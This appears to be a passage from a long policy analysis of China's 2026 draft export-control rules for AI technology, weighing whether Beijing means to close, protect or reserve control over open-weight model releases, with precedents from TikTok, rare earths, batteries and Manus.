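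China would also lose by closing its most capable models. Schaefer, who expects Beijing to control the pace of releases, says a permanent ban would mean "ceding the most momentum China has ever gained". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint November report that China deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, with state policy and capital behind the effort. If the committee is right, closing the models now would undercut that strategy. But the committee also found that China had begun to make money from this dependence, and Beijing could restrict its best models once enough foreign customers relied on Chinese ones.

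State support for openness could change. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from the Stanford University AI institute HAI, found that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open-weight models and warned that this support was not guaranteed to continue.

### The problem of the automatic licence

In the draft, MOFCOM promised open-source release an automatic licence, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with this view. A government that had decided to stop large open releases could have listed frontier models as prohibited technology, or restricted them without mentioning open source.

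The ministries also had a stricter design available. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable convened by a court within China's Supreme People's Court. Developers would file a form for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face substantive export controls and a security assessment. Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed. By late July, according to Cheung and Wang, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining this kind of scheme to the public.

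The draft has a similar structure but requires less of developers. It leaves ordinary models unrestricted and requires a filing for frontier models, which is roughly what Chen proposed for basic ones. The prohibition on exporting large models trained on core data comes closest to Chen's top level, but it depends on the training data rather than on how dangerous the model is. A model with exceptional hacking skills and harmless training data would qualify for the automatic licence, unless it came under one of the cyber entries. This gap suggests that the ministries did not mean to keep dangerous weights in China.

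Defenders of the closure view reply that the rules are only a first step. Once the catalogue lists frontier models, the ministries can lower the size limit from 2 trillion parameters, count the top twenty models instead of the top ten, or move a class of models from restricted to prohibited. These changes would require only another revision of the catalogue, not a new law, and the revision the ministries proposed in January 2025 took effect about six months later. MOFCOM could tighten licensing even faster, without revising the catalogue, by starting to ask for test results or taking weeks to answer applications.

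All of this is true and matters to anyone who depends on future releases, but it shows only that Beijing could close its most capable models. A government that intended to keep approving releases, but wanted a safeguard for emergencies, would write the same rules. Showing that Beijing has already decided to close them would require evidence of how officials use the power, which the draft can't provide.

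In July, Schaefer made a guess that lies between the two: Beijing would probably let foreigners use a new model online at once but withhold the weights until the model had passed a security assessment or received a licence. The draft would allow this, and the length of the delay would depend on how automatic the licence turns out to be.

### What would confirm it

If Beijing is closing its most capable models, MOFCOM will probably refuse or delay open releases above the frontier thresholds. For comparison, before the draft, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights eleven days later, a day ahead of schedule. Delays of months for similar models whose developers had promised the weights sooner would be good evidence of closure. A refusal might never become public, because a company could announce that its new model is available only through an API. Broken promises to release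 weights may therefore be easier to find than official decisions.

If the closure view is right, the best open Chinese models should also fall further behind the best closed ones after the ministries adopt the catalogue. One measure of the gap is how long open models take to match a closed model's benchmark score. If a closed model reaches a score in March and no open one matches it until June, the gap is three months.

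However, companies also have commercial reasons to widen the same gap. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only through an API while publishing most of the Qwen family. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between a technical team that wanted to release weights in full and managers who prioritized API revenue. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April finding by the newsletter ChinaTalk that some developers had begun to withhold their newest weights because they could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away. Goldman Sachs expected that developers might instead keep their weights open but charge cloud platforms for hosting them (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

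A company's own safety rules can also keep its most capable models closed. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, so a model may be approved for only one of them. The company says it remains committed to open weights. It will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and with the leading closed models, presumably to judge how much danger a release would add. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes the policy's limits on releasing weights. If DeepSeek offers its next large model only as a service, that may be the company's own choice.

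Looking at developers that still want to publish helps separate state policy from these other causes. Commercial pressure would lead some companies to close models of many sizes while others kept publishing. Restrictive licensing would affect even the most committed open developers, but only for models above the thresholds.

Releases under interim registration are a weak test of the view that Beijing is closing its most capable models, because the announcement lists no grounds on which MOFCOM could refuse a registration. Licensing will be a stronger test once the ministries adopt the catalogue, which would be in spring 2027 if they take as long as they did in 2025. If several models above the thresholds then receive licences within days, including at least one with hacking skills close to those of the best American models, the view would be hard to maintain.

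## The view that the draft protects open release

MOFCOM says the draft protects open models. Chinese state media and several Chinese lawyers agree, and some foreign specialists, including Brand and Lambert, think the alarm abroad was overblown.

They argue that a narrow list of controls gives developers legal certainty, which makes everything not on the list safer to export. Without a clear list, a Chinese developer has to guess which exports the government might object to later, and a cautious developer holds back. A list with numerical limits lets the developer show that a model is outside the controls, and an automatic licence provides a lawful way to publish a model that is inside them.

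### MOFCOM's reasons

MOFCOM told reporters on 16 October that the AI entries are meant to prevent misuse and to encourage open source and international cooperation. On misuse, the spokesperson gave the example of technology for generating malicious code, which non-state groups could use to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems. The spokesperson presented the automatic licence and the public-domain exclusion as ways to encourage open source and cooperation.

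The example explains the prohibition on malicious-code technology but not the frontier thresholds. The spokesperson didn't say why a model should be restricted for having 2 trillion parameters or ranking in the global top ten. Size and rank could serve as rough signs of danger, since the most capable models can also do the most harm, but MOFCOM didn't make that argument.

The spokesperson also said that "the vast majority" of AI technologies would "remain freely exportable" (English wording from China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). This is very likely true of published models, because most are far too small to meet the thresholds. But the few that would need a licence include the most capable ones, so people waiting for the next Kimi have little reason to be reassured.

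Ren Qing, a partner at Global Law Office in Beijing, told China Daily that the additions cover only core, foundational and advanced technologies and so would not unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, made the more modest point that in most cases an export control is not an export ban, as summarised in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

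MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. AsiaOne described it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. The rules name no country, so MOFCOM's statement accurately describes the text, whatever the motive.

If the ministries did not mean to stop open releases, they may have been concerned about sales of Chinese AI companies to foreign buyers. 荣 traces the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. Such a sale gives one foreign company the technology and the staff, whereas Chinese and foreign companies can download an open model equally easily. A government worried mainly about such sales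 could treat open release lightly, as the draft does. Yet 荣 also writes that the draft begins a stage of "technology sovereignty first", so even this fairly sympathetic account does not put openness above control.

### Xi Jinping's call for open source

The best evidence that openness has support above MOFCOM is Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July, ten days after Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Openness was the first of his four points, and the second was security, including laws and monitoring systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

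MOFCOM's October answers borrow heavily from the speech, repeating its language about shared prosperity, common security, inherent and secondary risks, and human control. They put security first and openness second, but a statement about export controls would naturally begin with security, so the order proves little. The borrowing is more significant because it ties the draft to a policy that Xi set in public. Officials who closed off open release in general would have to explain how this fitted the president's words.

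They would have less trouble refusing a single model. Xi's second point would justify withholding one that officials considered dangerous, and the speech gives no test for which models are dangerous. Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint Beijing often makes about Washington. A broad Chinese ban on open weights would invite the same complaint.

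### The argument from state television

The fullest defence of the draft appeared on 22 October in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account of China's state broadcaster, CCTV. The article also announced the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations. According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, by Stan (2026), neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. The Yuyuan Tantian article is a useful guide to how the authorities want companies and foreigners to understand the draft, but it doesn't independently confirm what MOFCOM says.

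The paper argues that MOFCOM explained what is not controlled at greater length and more specifically than what is. This is true of the spokesperson's answers, which name only two of the 23 AI technologies but list about a dozen kinds of AI export that are exempt or get easier treatment. But the annex, which defines the controls, lists the controlled technologies and their technical limits. The paper also does not distinguish between exports that need no licence, such as API access, and exports that need one on easier terms, such as publishing a new restricted model.

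Yuyuan Tantian says the rules focus on sensitive data, sensitive uses, and the chips and networks used in large computing clusters. It mentions the frontier thresholds, which matter most for open weights, only later, as an example of how numerical limits spare companies from guessing what regulators want.

The article then contrasts China with the United States. It cites the AI Diffusion Framework, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2025 to control exports of advanced chips and some model weights by destination. It also cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coalition of democracies that would control the AI supply chain. According to the article, China applies objective technical limits without sorting countries into camps.

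This comparison is too favourable to the draft. The US framework, which Washington withdrew in May 2025, did not control published open weights, whereas the draft would require a licence for the largest new ones. China's plan also treats countries differently, because MOFCOM has promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions on the draft, described the process to Yuyuan Tantian. They said the authorities began work in the first half of 2026 and asked research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies to assess the plans. They also said that the control points in some AI entries had changed since an initial draft a few months earlier, to keep up with the industry, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. In July, the Trivium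 China Podcast discussed talks with AI companies, which supports the claim that officials consulted them.

The lawyers did not say which control points changed, or in which direction. If officials had raised the size limit from 1 trillion to 2 trillion parameters because developers objected, that would be strong evidence that the officials wanted to protect open release. A small adjustment to a chip entry would be very little evidence of this. Liu Hongmei added that the rules would not disrupt companies' overseas plans, since they could apply for a licence to export a restricted technology. But according to the article, companies now want clearer operating guidance, which suggests that the draft has not yet given them the certainty its supporters describe.

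The writers also argue that openness helps safety. Training a top model can take tens of thousands of accelerator cards, but testing one takes far fewer, so once the weights are public, universities, small companies and governments can look for dangerous behaviour themselves and build tools against it. This partly answers the fear that open weights spread dangerous abilities, but finding a flaw doesn't repair copies people have already downloaded.

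Near the end, the article describes the export system as a state capability that China needs to build. It would let China shape international rules and let regulators carry out "targeted interception" of transfers that threaten national security, including those disguised as business cooperation. The article does not apply this to open releases, and disguised cooperation sounds more like the Manus deal. Still, the article calls for a system that can stop exports as well as reassure exporters.

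### Assurances and licences

Developers cannot enforce a spokesperson's promise of automatic licences, and MOFCOM could change its position next year without breaking any rule. Supporters can reply that breaking the promise would embarrass MOFCOM, because its explanation also went out through the state news agency Xinhua the same evening and companies are now planning around it. The prospect of embarrassment probably protects routine releases, but it offers less protection in an emergency, when officials might think a refusal is worth it. The ministries could strengthen the promise by writing it into the body of the final announcement.

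The licence requirement is harder to explain if MOFCOM means to approve every open release, because it could exempt them instead. The draft already excludes public technology, and MOFCOM leaves service access outside the controls.

Supporters can point out that restricted technologies need a licence by definition, so once the ministries had listed frontier models to control private transfers, an automatic licence was a simple way to let open releases through. MOFCOM would also learn which models companies are publishing. But registration provides the same information, and the ministries could make registration permanent. A licence is more useful than registration only if officials want the option of asking questions, delaying or refusing. The draft may therefore protect open release in ordinary times, but it does not give developers a right to publish.

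### What China gains from openness

The legal protection is incomplete, so this view depends largely on China's own interest in keeping its models open. Open weights reach customers that a Chinese API cannot, such as a bank that will not send its data to China. Some who try an open model later pay its developer for hosting or support. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times that the stakes of a cut-off could be enormous for the Chinese AI industry, as well as for users abroad.

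The government is also helping Chinese technology companies expand overseas. On 21 August, the country's internet regulator published an action plan for 2026 to 2030 that aims to make digital businesses, including AI companies, more competitive abroad, according to the Trivium China Podcast. The plan also includes pointed language about how they behave there, so the support comes with more supervision.

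Widely used models can influence technical standards too. When engineers abroad fine-tune Qwen or write software around it, as the makers of Singapore's Sea-Lion did, other products have to work with its design choices. MOFCOM evidently cares about standards, because it offers automatic licences for exports needed to take part in international standards work.

Openness also has diplomatic value. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called open source an important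 way to share AI's benefits and praised China's record on it, according to Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立* (2026). Beijing would lose much of that goodwill if its best models stopped being available a few months later.

MOFCOM has promised members of the new organisation "more convenience and support" for exports they need for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. It hasn't said what this means. Open releases are already supposed to get an automatic licence, so the promise would probably help most with private transfers. For example, if a ministry in Laos wanted an unpublished Chinese model on its own servers, the developer would otherwise need an ordinary licence. A private company in a member country couldn't assume its purchases qualified.

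The promise also gives China a possible reason to prefer private transfers. China cannot reserve open weights for its partners, because anyone can download them, including companies in the United States. If China came to value rewarding members over reaching the whole world, it could license its best models to them privately.

### Whether clear rules reassure customers

Some people in the Chinese AI business say the draft has already made selling abroad easier. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) quotes an unnamed brokerage analyst, who said that many foreign customers had held back over compliance concerns and that a working registration process would increase their trust. The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses overseas, also unnamed, said that smaller companies had expanded cautiously because they had to judge the legal limits for themselves. The founder expected more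 open-source developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax in registering.

The founder's account of caution among small developers is believable because it describes the founder's own part of the industry. The claim about foreign customers is second-hand, and the article quotes none of them. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports a second Yuyuan Tantian post, which said that internet users overseas were urging other Chinese developers to follow the two companies. A state media account chose those comments, and they are weak evidence of what foreign customers, such as a bank's compliance department, think.

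The draft also gives more certainty about some models than others. A start-up with a small model trained on public web pages can be fairly sure that it needs no licence, but a developer whose model is close to the top ten cannot. Zhao Qiuyan, an engineer at a machinery industry institute who supports the draft, praised its precision in Global Times but misread it as prohibiting "core large models" and restricting "important" ones. The draft uses "core" and "important" to describe the training data.

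### What this view predicts

If the draft protects open release, MOFCOM should grant automatic licences within hours or days once the catalogue takes effect, without asking developers to justify each model. Chinese companies should also keep publishing the weights of models that rank among the world's ten best.

The final catalogue will be an earlier test of this view. If the ministries wanted to give developers certainty, they would write the automatic licence for open-source AI into the announcement, name the ranking they intend to use and publish the guidance companies have asked for. They would also raise the size limit in later revisions as models grow, in keeping with MOFCOM's promise to remove outdated technologies.

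Outsiders can also check MOFCOM's claim that the controls target no country. If it is true, licences for open releases should arrive as quickly during a trade dispute with the United States as at other times.

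## The view that Beijing is reserving a power to stop releases

Some observers expect Chinese developers to keep publishing their models but still consider the draft important. They think Beijing does not want to stop releases now but wants the legal power to do so. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her 23 October column in The Straits Times that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can".

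*China won’t stop its AI from going global*, which appeared a day later, argues instead that the power concerns how models move abroad, and that Beijing wants more oversight when the underlying technology is transferred to foreign servers. This describes the draft accurately but gives little reassurance to people who download weights, since the download is itself the transfer.

荣 reads the catalogue as a warning to Chinese companies about which technologies count as "national core assets", given in advance so that nobody can later complain of not having been told. 荣 pairs it with State Council rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July. Those rules govern what a company does with its staff and shares, while the catalogue would define the technology it can't take abroad.

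In July, Kendra Schaefer predicted on the Trivium China Podcast that, after Meta's attempt to buy Manus, regulators would spend the next couple of years giving themselves "options for saying no". They had to weigh the competitiveness of Chinese models against security and control, and in her experience China usually looks for a compromise when such interests conflict. A power held in reserve is such a compromise, because it burdens developers little until regulators use it.

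Brand and Lambert remark that specialists see the draft as a framework for later use, which fits this view. Whether Beijing ever uses it depends more on how MOFCOM handles the applications than on how the entries are worded.

### Openness and security in Chinese policy

Webster made the fullest case for this view in August, before the draft came out. He argued that the Chinese government wants both open models and control over them, and "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance".

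Webster was answering people who thought Xi's July speech had settled the matter in favour of openness. Xi has paired development and security for years. In 2014 he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasising both equally. The phrase about open source and openness also goes back years, to a 2017 national AI plan whose drafters were thinking of shared technology in general and could not have had large language models in mind. Webster accepts that the phrase now refers to open weights, but he doesn't read its reappearance as a new promise.

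Webster doubts that fear of dissent would lead Beijing to stop releases. Chinese internet users have to verify their identity at several points, the authorities watch the large platforms closely, and developers build some political limits into the weights themselves. He thinks an attack using a Chinese model's coding capabilities is much more likely to prompt such a move.

But he also counts some practical benefits of openness unrelated to diplomacy. Open releases help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also help Chinese companies cope with a shortage of chips, which makes it hard to serve all their users while training their next models, because a developer needs fewer chips when others host its model. That benefit would shrink if Chinese companies obtained more chips, so Beijing's interest in open weights may not be permanent.

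The newsletter AI Under Heaven reached a similar conclusion in July, arguing that opening up and closing off both have a place in China's national interest, so the choice is not "either-or". A government in that position has good reason to keep the power to stop releases, since it can then approve them while it learns what the models do abroad and change its mind later.

### What a licence adds to informal pressure

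Beijing could already stop a release. Webster says so, mentioning "legal or other means", and officials had open channels to the largest developers well before October. One ministry was already meeting Alibaba and Z.ai, and either company would very probably have held back a model if the ministry had asked. So the draft may add less to Beijing's power than this view implies.

The ministries treated posting weights online as an export, which settles one legal question that Schaefer raised in July. They used the catalogue, one of two instruments she had said MOFCOM might use. The other was the control list for dual-use goods, through which MOFCOM licenses rare earths.

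More importantly, a licence requirement would let officials hold up a release by doing nothing, because the developer would have to wait for the ministry's approval. An official who was unsure could leave the application undecided. Without the requirement, officials who want to stop a release have to learn of it, agree that it is a problem and reach the company before it uploads the weights. The requirement would therefore give the ministry much more control, even if it seldom used that control.

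Interim registration gives MOFCOM only part of this power. The ministry learns of a release beforehand, but if it objects, it still has to contact the company informally. Both registration and licensing also cover companies that officials don't regularly meet, such as a start-up whose first large model unexpectedly ranks among the world's top ten.

Informal pressure also has advantages for a government, because a private request leaves no formal decision that a company can show to its investors or that foreign newspapers can report. Some refusals might therefore never reach the licensing system, since a developer who heard that an application was unwelcome would not file one.

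MOFCOM may also be less deliberate than this view assumes. According to a Trivium summary copied on the website Personal Learnings, Chinese researchers called their country's management of the catalogue "weak". They found it opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic, and proposed a three-test framework, modelled on American practice, for choosing which technologies to restrict. The draft could be partly an attempt to fix a neglected system. A slow office could also delay releases without anyone in Beijing having decided to.

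### How an unused power could still matter

Even if MOFCOM never refuses a release, people may act differently because it could. The evidence for this varies a good deal between groups.

Developers have the clearest motive to anticipate official objections. A company that has spent months preparing a launch does not want officials to object at the end, so it may remove anything likely to cause trouble before it applies for a licence. Moonshot cut cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it had other reasons, including the attention of the American and British governments, and there is no evidence that the expected licence was one of them. Moonshot also kept the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, far above the threshold for requiring a licence.

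The size limit allows a better test. If developers want to avoid the licence, several new models should appear just below 2 trillion parameters and few just above. Economists look for the same kind of bunching around tax thresholds. The ranking criterion gives no such evidence, because developers don't aim to rank just outside the top ten.

The draft could even encourage open releases for a few months. A developer with a large model almost ready has a reason to publish it under interim registration, before it needs permission. The public-domain exclusion would then protect those weights permanently. A cluster of large releases early in 2027 would therefore be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

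The claim about investors rests on an American episode. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products in early June 2026 because of their hacking capabilities, and had lifted them by 9 July. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in Z.ai rose more than 30 percent in one day in mid-June, after the company released GLM-5.2. Z.ai told its followers that "some frontier models can suddenly become unavailable" and presented its own as the alternative. The rise in the share price doesn't show whether investors valued reliable access or just a good new model. The American controls were also in force at the time, so the episode provides little evidence about the effect of a power that nobody has used.

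No comparable evidence links the Chinese draft to a fall in the value of Chinese developers. Ting Peng, a lawyer at BZW Law Firm quoted by China Money Network, expects the registration duty to affect cross-border investment and corporate deals, but mostly in biopharmaceuticals. If investors begin to worry, start-ups would be affected first, because they attract money partly through open releases.

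The third claim is that governments will bargain over access to Chinese models. The draft came soon after Xi visited the United States and Washington and Beijing then agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. The trade specialist Wendy Cutler said the proposal showed how fragile the truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate with restrictions of its own. Her warning is about retaliation, and there is no sign yet that either government has offered or demanded access to models.

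Threatening to withhold open weights would also give Beijing little leverage over Washington, which is itself trying to restrict Chinese models. Schaefer and her host, Andrew Polk, discussed American moves to keep the models out, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. American companies that use the models would still object if Beijing withheld them. The threat would be more effective against countries that have few alternatives, but Beijing can't withhold an open release from one country alone, so private licences would suit that purpose much better.

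Users were advised to change their plans before officials had decided anything. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* appeared while the talks were still going on. Its author did not expect Chinese open models to disappear, but suggested that readers stop taking every future release for granted. This is direct evidence that a power can affect people's planning before it is used or even written down, though it doesn't show how many followed the advice.

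### A view that fits most outcomes

The reserve-power view is hard to refute because its supporters can interpret MOFCOM's approval of a release as Beijing holding the power in reserve, and a refusal as Beijing using it. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days of the announcement, which is consistent with all three views.

A simple calculation shows how slowly approvals would tell against it. Suppose MOFCOM refuses a share *p* of the open releases that need a licence, and that refusals fall at random. The chance of seeing no refusal in *n* releases is:

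P(no refusal) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If MOFCOM refuses one release in twenty, the chance that ten in a row are all approved is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Ten straight approvals would then be quite likely under this view and nearly certain if the draft protects open release, so they would be weak evidence for choosing between the two. The chance falls below 5 percent only after 59 approvals in a row, which could take years because few models exceed the frontier thresholds.

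But people who hold this view expect refusals mainly at politically important moments, such as a breakdown in trade talks, a new round of American chip controls, or an attack that investigators trace to a Chinese model. A handful of prompt approvals during a crisis would therefore be stronger evidence against the view than dozens in a quiet year.

The timing of refusals would also distinguish this view from its rivals. If Beijing is closing its most capable models, refusals should depend on a model's capabilities and become more common as models improve. If Beijing is reserving a power to stop releases, it could treat two similar models differently a few months apart because relations with Washington had changed. Routine approvals with a rare refusal of that kind would be hard to explain any other way. A single refusal after a serious cyberattack would be more ambiguous, since officials could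 be responding to both the danger and the politics.

The final catalogue could count against the view much sooner. If the ministries exempt open-source release altogether, or bind themselves to grant every complete application within a few days, they will have given up most of the power they are said to be reserving. If they keep the promise of an automatic licence but state no deadline and no grounds for refusal, the view becomes more plausible, although careless drafting could also explain the omissions.

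### Where the three views part

Much of the dispute is about the word "automatic". Those who think the draft protects open release expect MOFCOM to grant the licence to anyone who applies properly. Those who expect closure think officials will treat it as an ordinary licence once a model worries them. A middle view is that approval will be automatic for most releases but discretionary for the few that matter. A developer choosing a launch date could not tell whether the first view or the middle one was right until an approval failed to arrive.

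Some of the disagreement is only about what to call a curb. MOFCOM could approve every release in 2027, yet one developer might wait three weeks, another might weaken its model's hacking skills to avoid questions, and a third might offer its model only through an API. Someone who counts refusals would find no curb, while someone who considers having to ask permission a curb would say it began when the catalogue took effect. For users abroad, the most useful measure is probably whether they can download a model as capable as the one they would otherwise have had, and how long they wait for it. By that measure, the three-week delay hardly matters, the weakened model matters to a few security teams, and the API-only model is a real loss, though perhaps not one that the state caused.

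The other disagreement is about how Beijing uses such a power once it has it. Fedasiuk's prediction of closure requires officials to use the power more as models improve. MOFCOM's assurances imply that the licence will remain a formality and that the ministries will drop technologies from the list as they age. Thorbecke's reading requires only that officials keep the power and bear it in mind. China has revised the catalogue several times since 2001 and already licenses exports of rare earths, so its past conduct gives some evidence of which outcome is likely.

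## How Beijing has used technology export controls before

Past cases can test the idea that Beijing keeps such powers in reserve, but the record has large gaps because the authorities do not routinely publish licensing decisions and companies that fail to get a licence have little reason to announce it. But a few prominent cases are well documented, and in several of them officials relied on laws other than the one behind the October draft.

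### Two sets of rules

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import and Export* (2020). The regulations define a technology export as a transfer out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation, and they mention patents, technical secrets and technical services. According to LexBlog, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) reads this definition as covering every means of transfer. A company may export technology that is not in the catalogue but must register the contract.

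The Export Control Law of 2020 governs dual-use items, which are goods (such as rare-earth metals) and technologies with both civilian and military uses. It has its own control list. MOFCOM has up to 45 working days to decide on a licence, but the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law* warns that decisions often take longer. Applications that raise national security concerns go to the State Council, China's cabinet, with no fixed deadline.

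The October draft belongs to the catalogue, but the ministries can use both systems for the same technology. When the ministries revised the catalogue in July 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce stated in its *Announcement on the Adjustment of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted* (2025) that dual-use technologies would come under export control management.

### Who grants a licence

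Provincial commerce departments normally handle licences for restricted technology. *Seeking Approval for Export and Import of Restrictive Technologies in China* (Lin and Zhao, 2010) describes a two-step procedure. Before any substantive negotiation with a foreign customer, the exporter applies to its provincial commerce department, which reviews the plan with the local science department and has 30 working days to decide. If they approve the plan, the exporter can negotiate and sign a contract, then apply for the export licence, which takes up to 15 more working days.

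The two steps can therefore take nine weeks, not counting the negotiation. They can take longer because the 30 days start only when the department considers the application complete. Lin and Zhao found no published criteria for refusing an application on national security grounds.

Their account is old, but the main features it describes seem to have lasted. The South China Morning Post's *China puts drones and laser tech on restricted export list* described the same two steps in 2020. CTILS's *FAQs regarding China Technology Import and Export Control* names the provincial bureau as the licensing authority in practice.

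This procedure suits a factory selling a process to one foreign buyer. It fits open release no better than the registration form does, so the ministries would have needed a different one even if they did not want to encourage openness. It is not yet clear whether provincial officials would also issue the automatic licences. If they did, developers in Hangzhou and Beijing might wait different lengths of time.

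### TikTok and the recommendation algorithm

In August 2020 the ministries overhauled the catalogue for the first time since 2008. The additions included technology for "personalized information push" services, which learn a user's preferences and choose content to match. TikTok depends on such technology. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business.

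Under the new entry, a sale that included the algorithm would need a Chinese licence. LexBlog reported at the time that Xinhua had published a professor's advice that ByteDance should study the revised catalogue before continuing the talks. ByteDance said in September that it had applied to Beijing's municipal commerce bureau for a licence. No decision became public, and the sale did not go through. American courts had also blocked Trump's planned ban on the app, and he lost the election that November, so the lack of a licence was one of several obstacles.

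The entry mattered again in 2025, after Congress had passed a law requiring the sale of TikTok's American business. After trade talks in Madrid that September, Chinese officials said they would review the export of TikTok's technology according to law. A joint venture controlled by investors from outside China took over that business in January 2026.

TikTok is the best example of Beijing using a catalogue entry in bargaining. The evidence that this was deliberate in 2020 is circumstantial, since MOFCOM presented the revision as an overdue update and the catalogue was twelve years old. The intent was clearer by 2025, when officials were discussing the export review alongside a trade negotiation.

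### Rare earths

China next revised the catalogue on 21 December 2023. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) counted 34 deletions, four additions and 37 changes, which cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134. The deletions make MOFCOM's current promise to remove AI technologies once they are no longer advanced somewhat more credible.

The ministries published the draft of the 2023 revision in December 2022 and took a year to adopt it, twice as long as they took in 2025. The revision took effect the day they issued it, so exporters had no transition period. If the ministries take a year again, the AI entries would not become binding until October 2027.

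The December 2023 text of China's export catalogue prohibits the export of several rare-earth technologies, including methods for separating the metals and for making samarium-cobalt and neodymium magnets. The item's number in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that it has been in the catalogue since 2008. Beijing has used this power continuously, as a ban, rather than holding it in reserve. Other rare-earth mining and smelting methods are only restricted, and no refused or delayed licence for them appears to be public.

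The better-known disputes over rare earths fall under the Export Control Law. In April 2025, soon after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for several of the metals and for magnets that contain them. It approved licences so slowly that some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines.

China announced much broader controls on 9 October 2025. According to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*, they covered some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. They also covered products made abroad with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology. Ten days earlier, the US Commerce Department had extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on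 Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman presented China's measures partly as a response to that rule. In November, Beijing suspended its new controls for a year as part of a truce with Washington.

MOFCOM itself linked the controls to an American decision and suspended them when relations improved, which is strong evidence that Beijing was using them to bargain. Trivium China (2025) describes dual-use controls as levers Beijing has used in retaliation. But these controls applied mainly to physical goods, which Beijing can withhold repeatedly.

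### Battery materials

On 15 July 2025 the ministries restricted technology for making battery cathode materials and for extracting lithium. Like the frontier thresholds for AI, the cathode entry uses performance figures to separate the most advanced technology from the rest. Exporting a process for making lithium iron phosphate, a common cathode material, requires a licence only if the powder reaches a set density, stores at least 160 milliampere-hours per gram and returns at least 97 percent of its charge in the first cycle.

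The ministries changed some of these figures after the public comment period. According to Project Blue's *China restricts export of battery cathode material and lithium extraction technologies* (2025), the ministries lowered the pressure at which a laboratory measures the powder's density from 300 to 220 megapascals. Powder packs less tightly at lower pressure, so fewer processes met the test if the required density stayed the same. The ministries also lowered the minimum density for iron phosphate, a raw material, which brought more processes under control. They could likewise tighten or loosen the AI thresholds before adopting them.

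There appear to be no public reports of a refusal or long delay under the battery entries. This is weak evidence that licensing is lenient, because the entries are less than a year and a half old and a battery maker negotiating a foreign factory would probably not disclose a difficult application. Some companies may also have dropped projects because of the entries before applying.

### Manus

In the most recent case, and the only one centred on an AI company, the Chinese government ordered the unwinding of Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The government did not use the catalogue, which makes this case the easiest to misread.

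On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM said it would assess whether the deal complied with several sets of rules, including those on technology exports. But the order of 27 April came from an office of the National Development and Reform Commission, under the rules for reviewing the national security effects of foreign investment. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* concludes that those rules are the only legal basis the authorities have confirmed. The authorities never announced a finding that Manus had exported controlled technology.

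There are two likely reasons. According to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), technology export controls do not let the government reverse a change of ownership, and this deal had closed in December. The catalogue also had no general entry for AI agents, which Manus makes. The October draft would add one, and under interim registration MOFCOM should learn of a similar deal before it closes.

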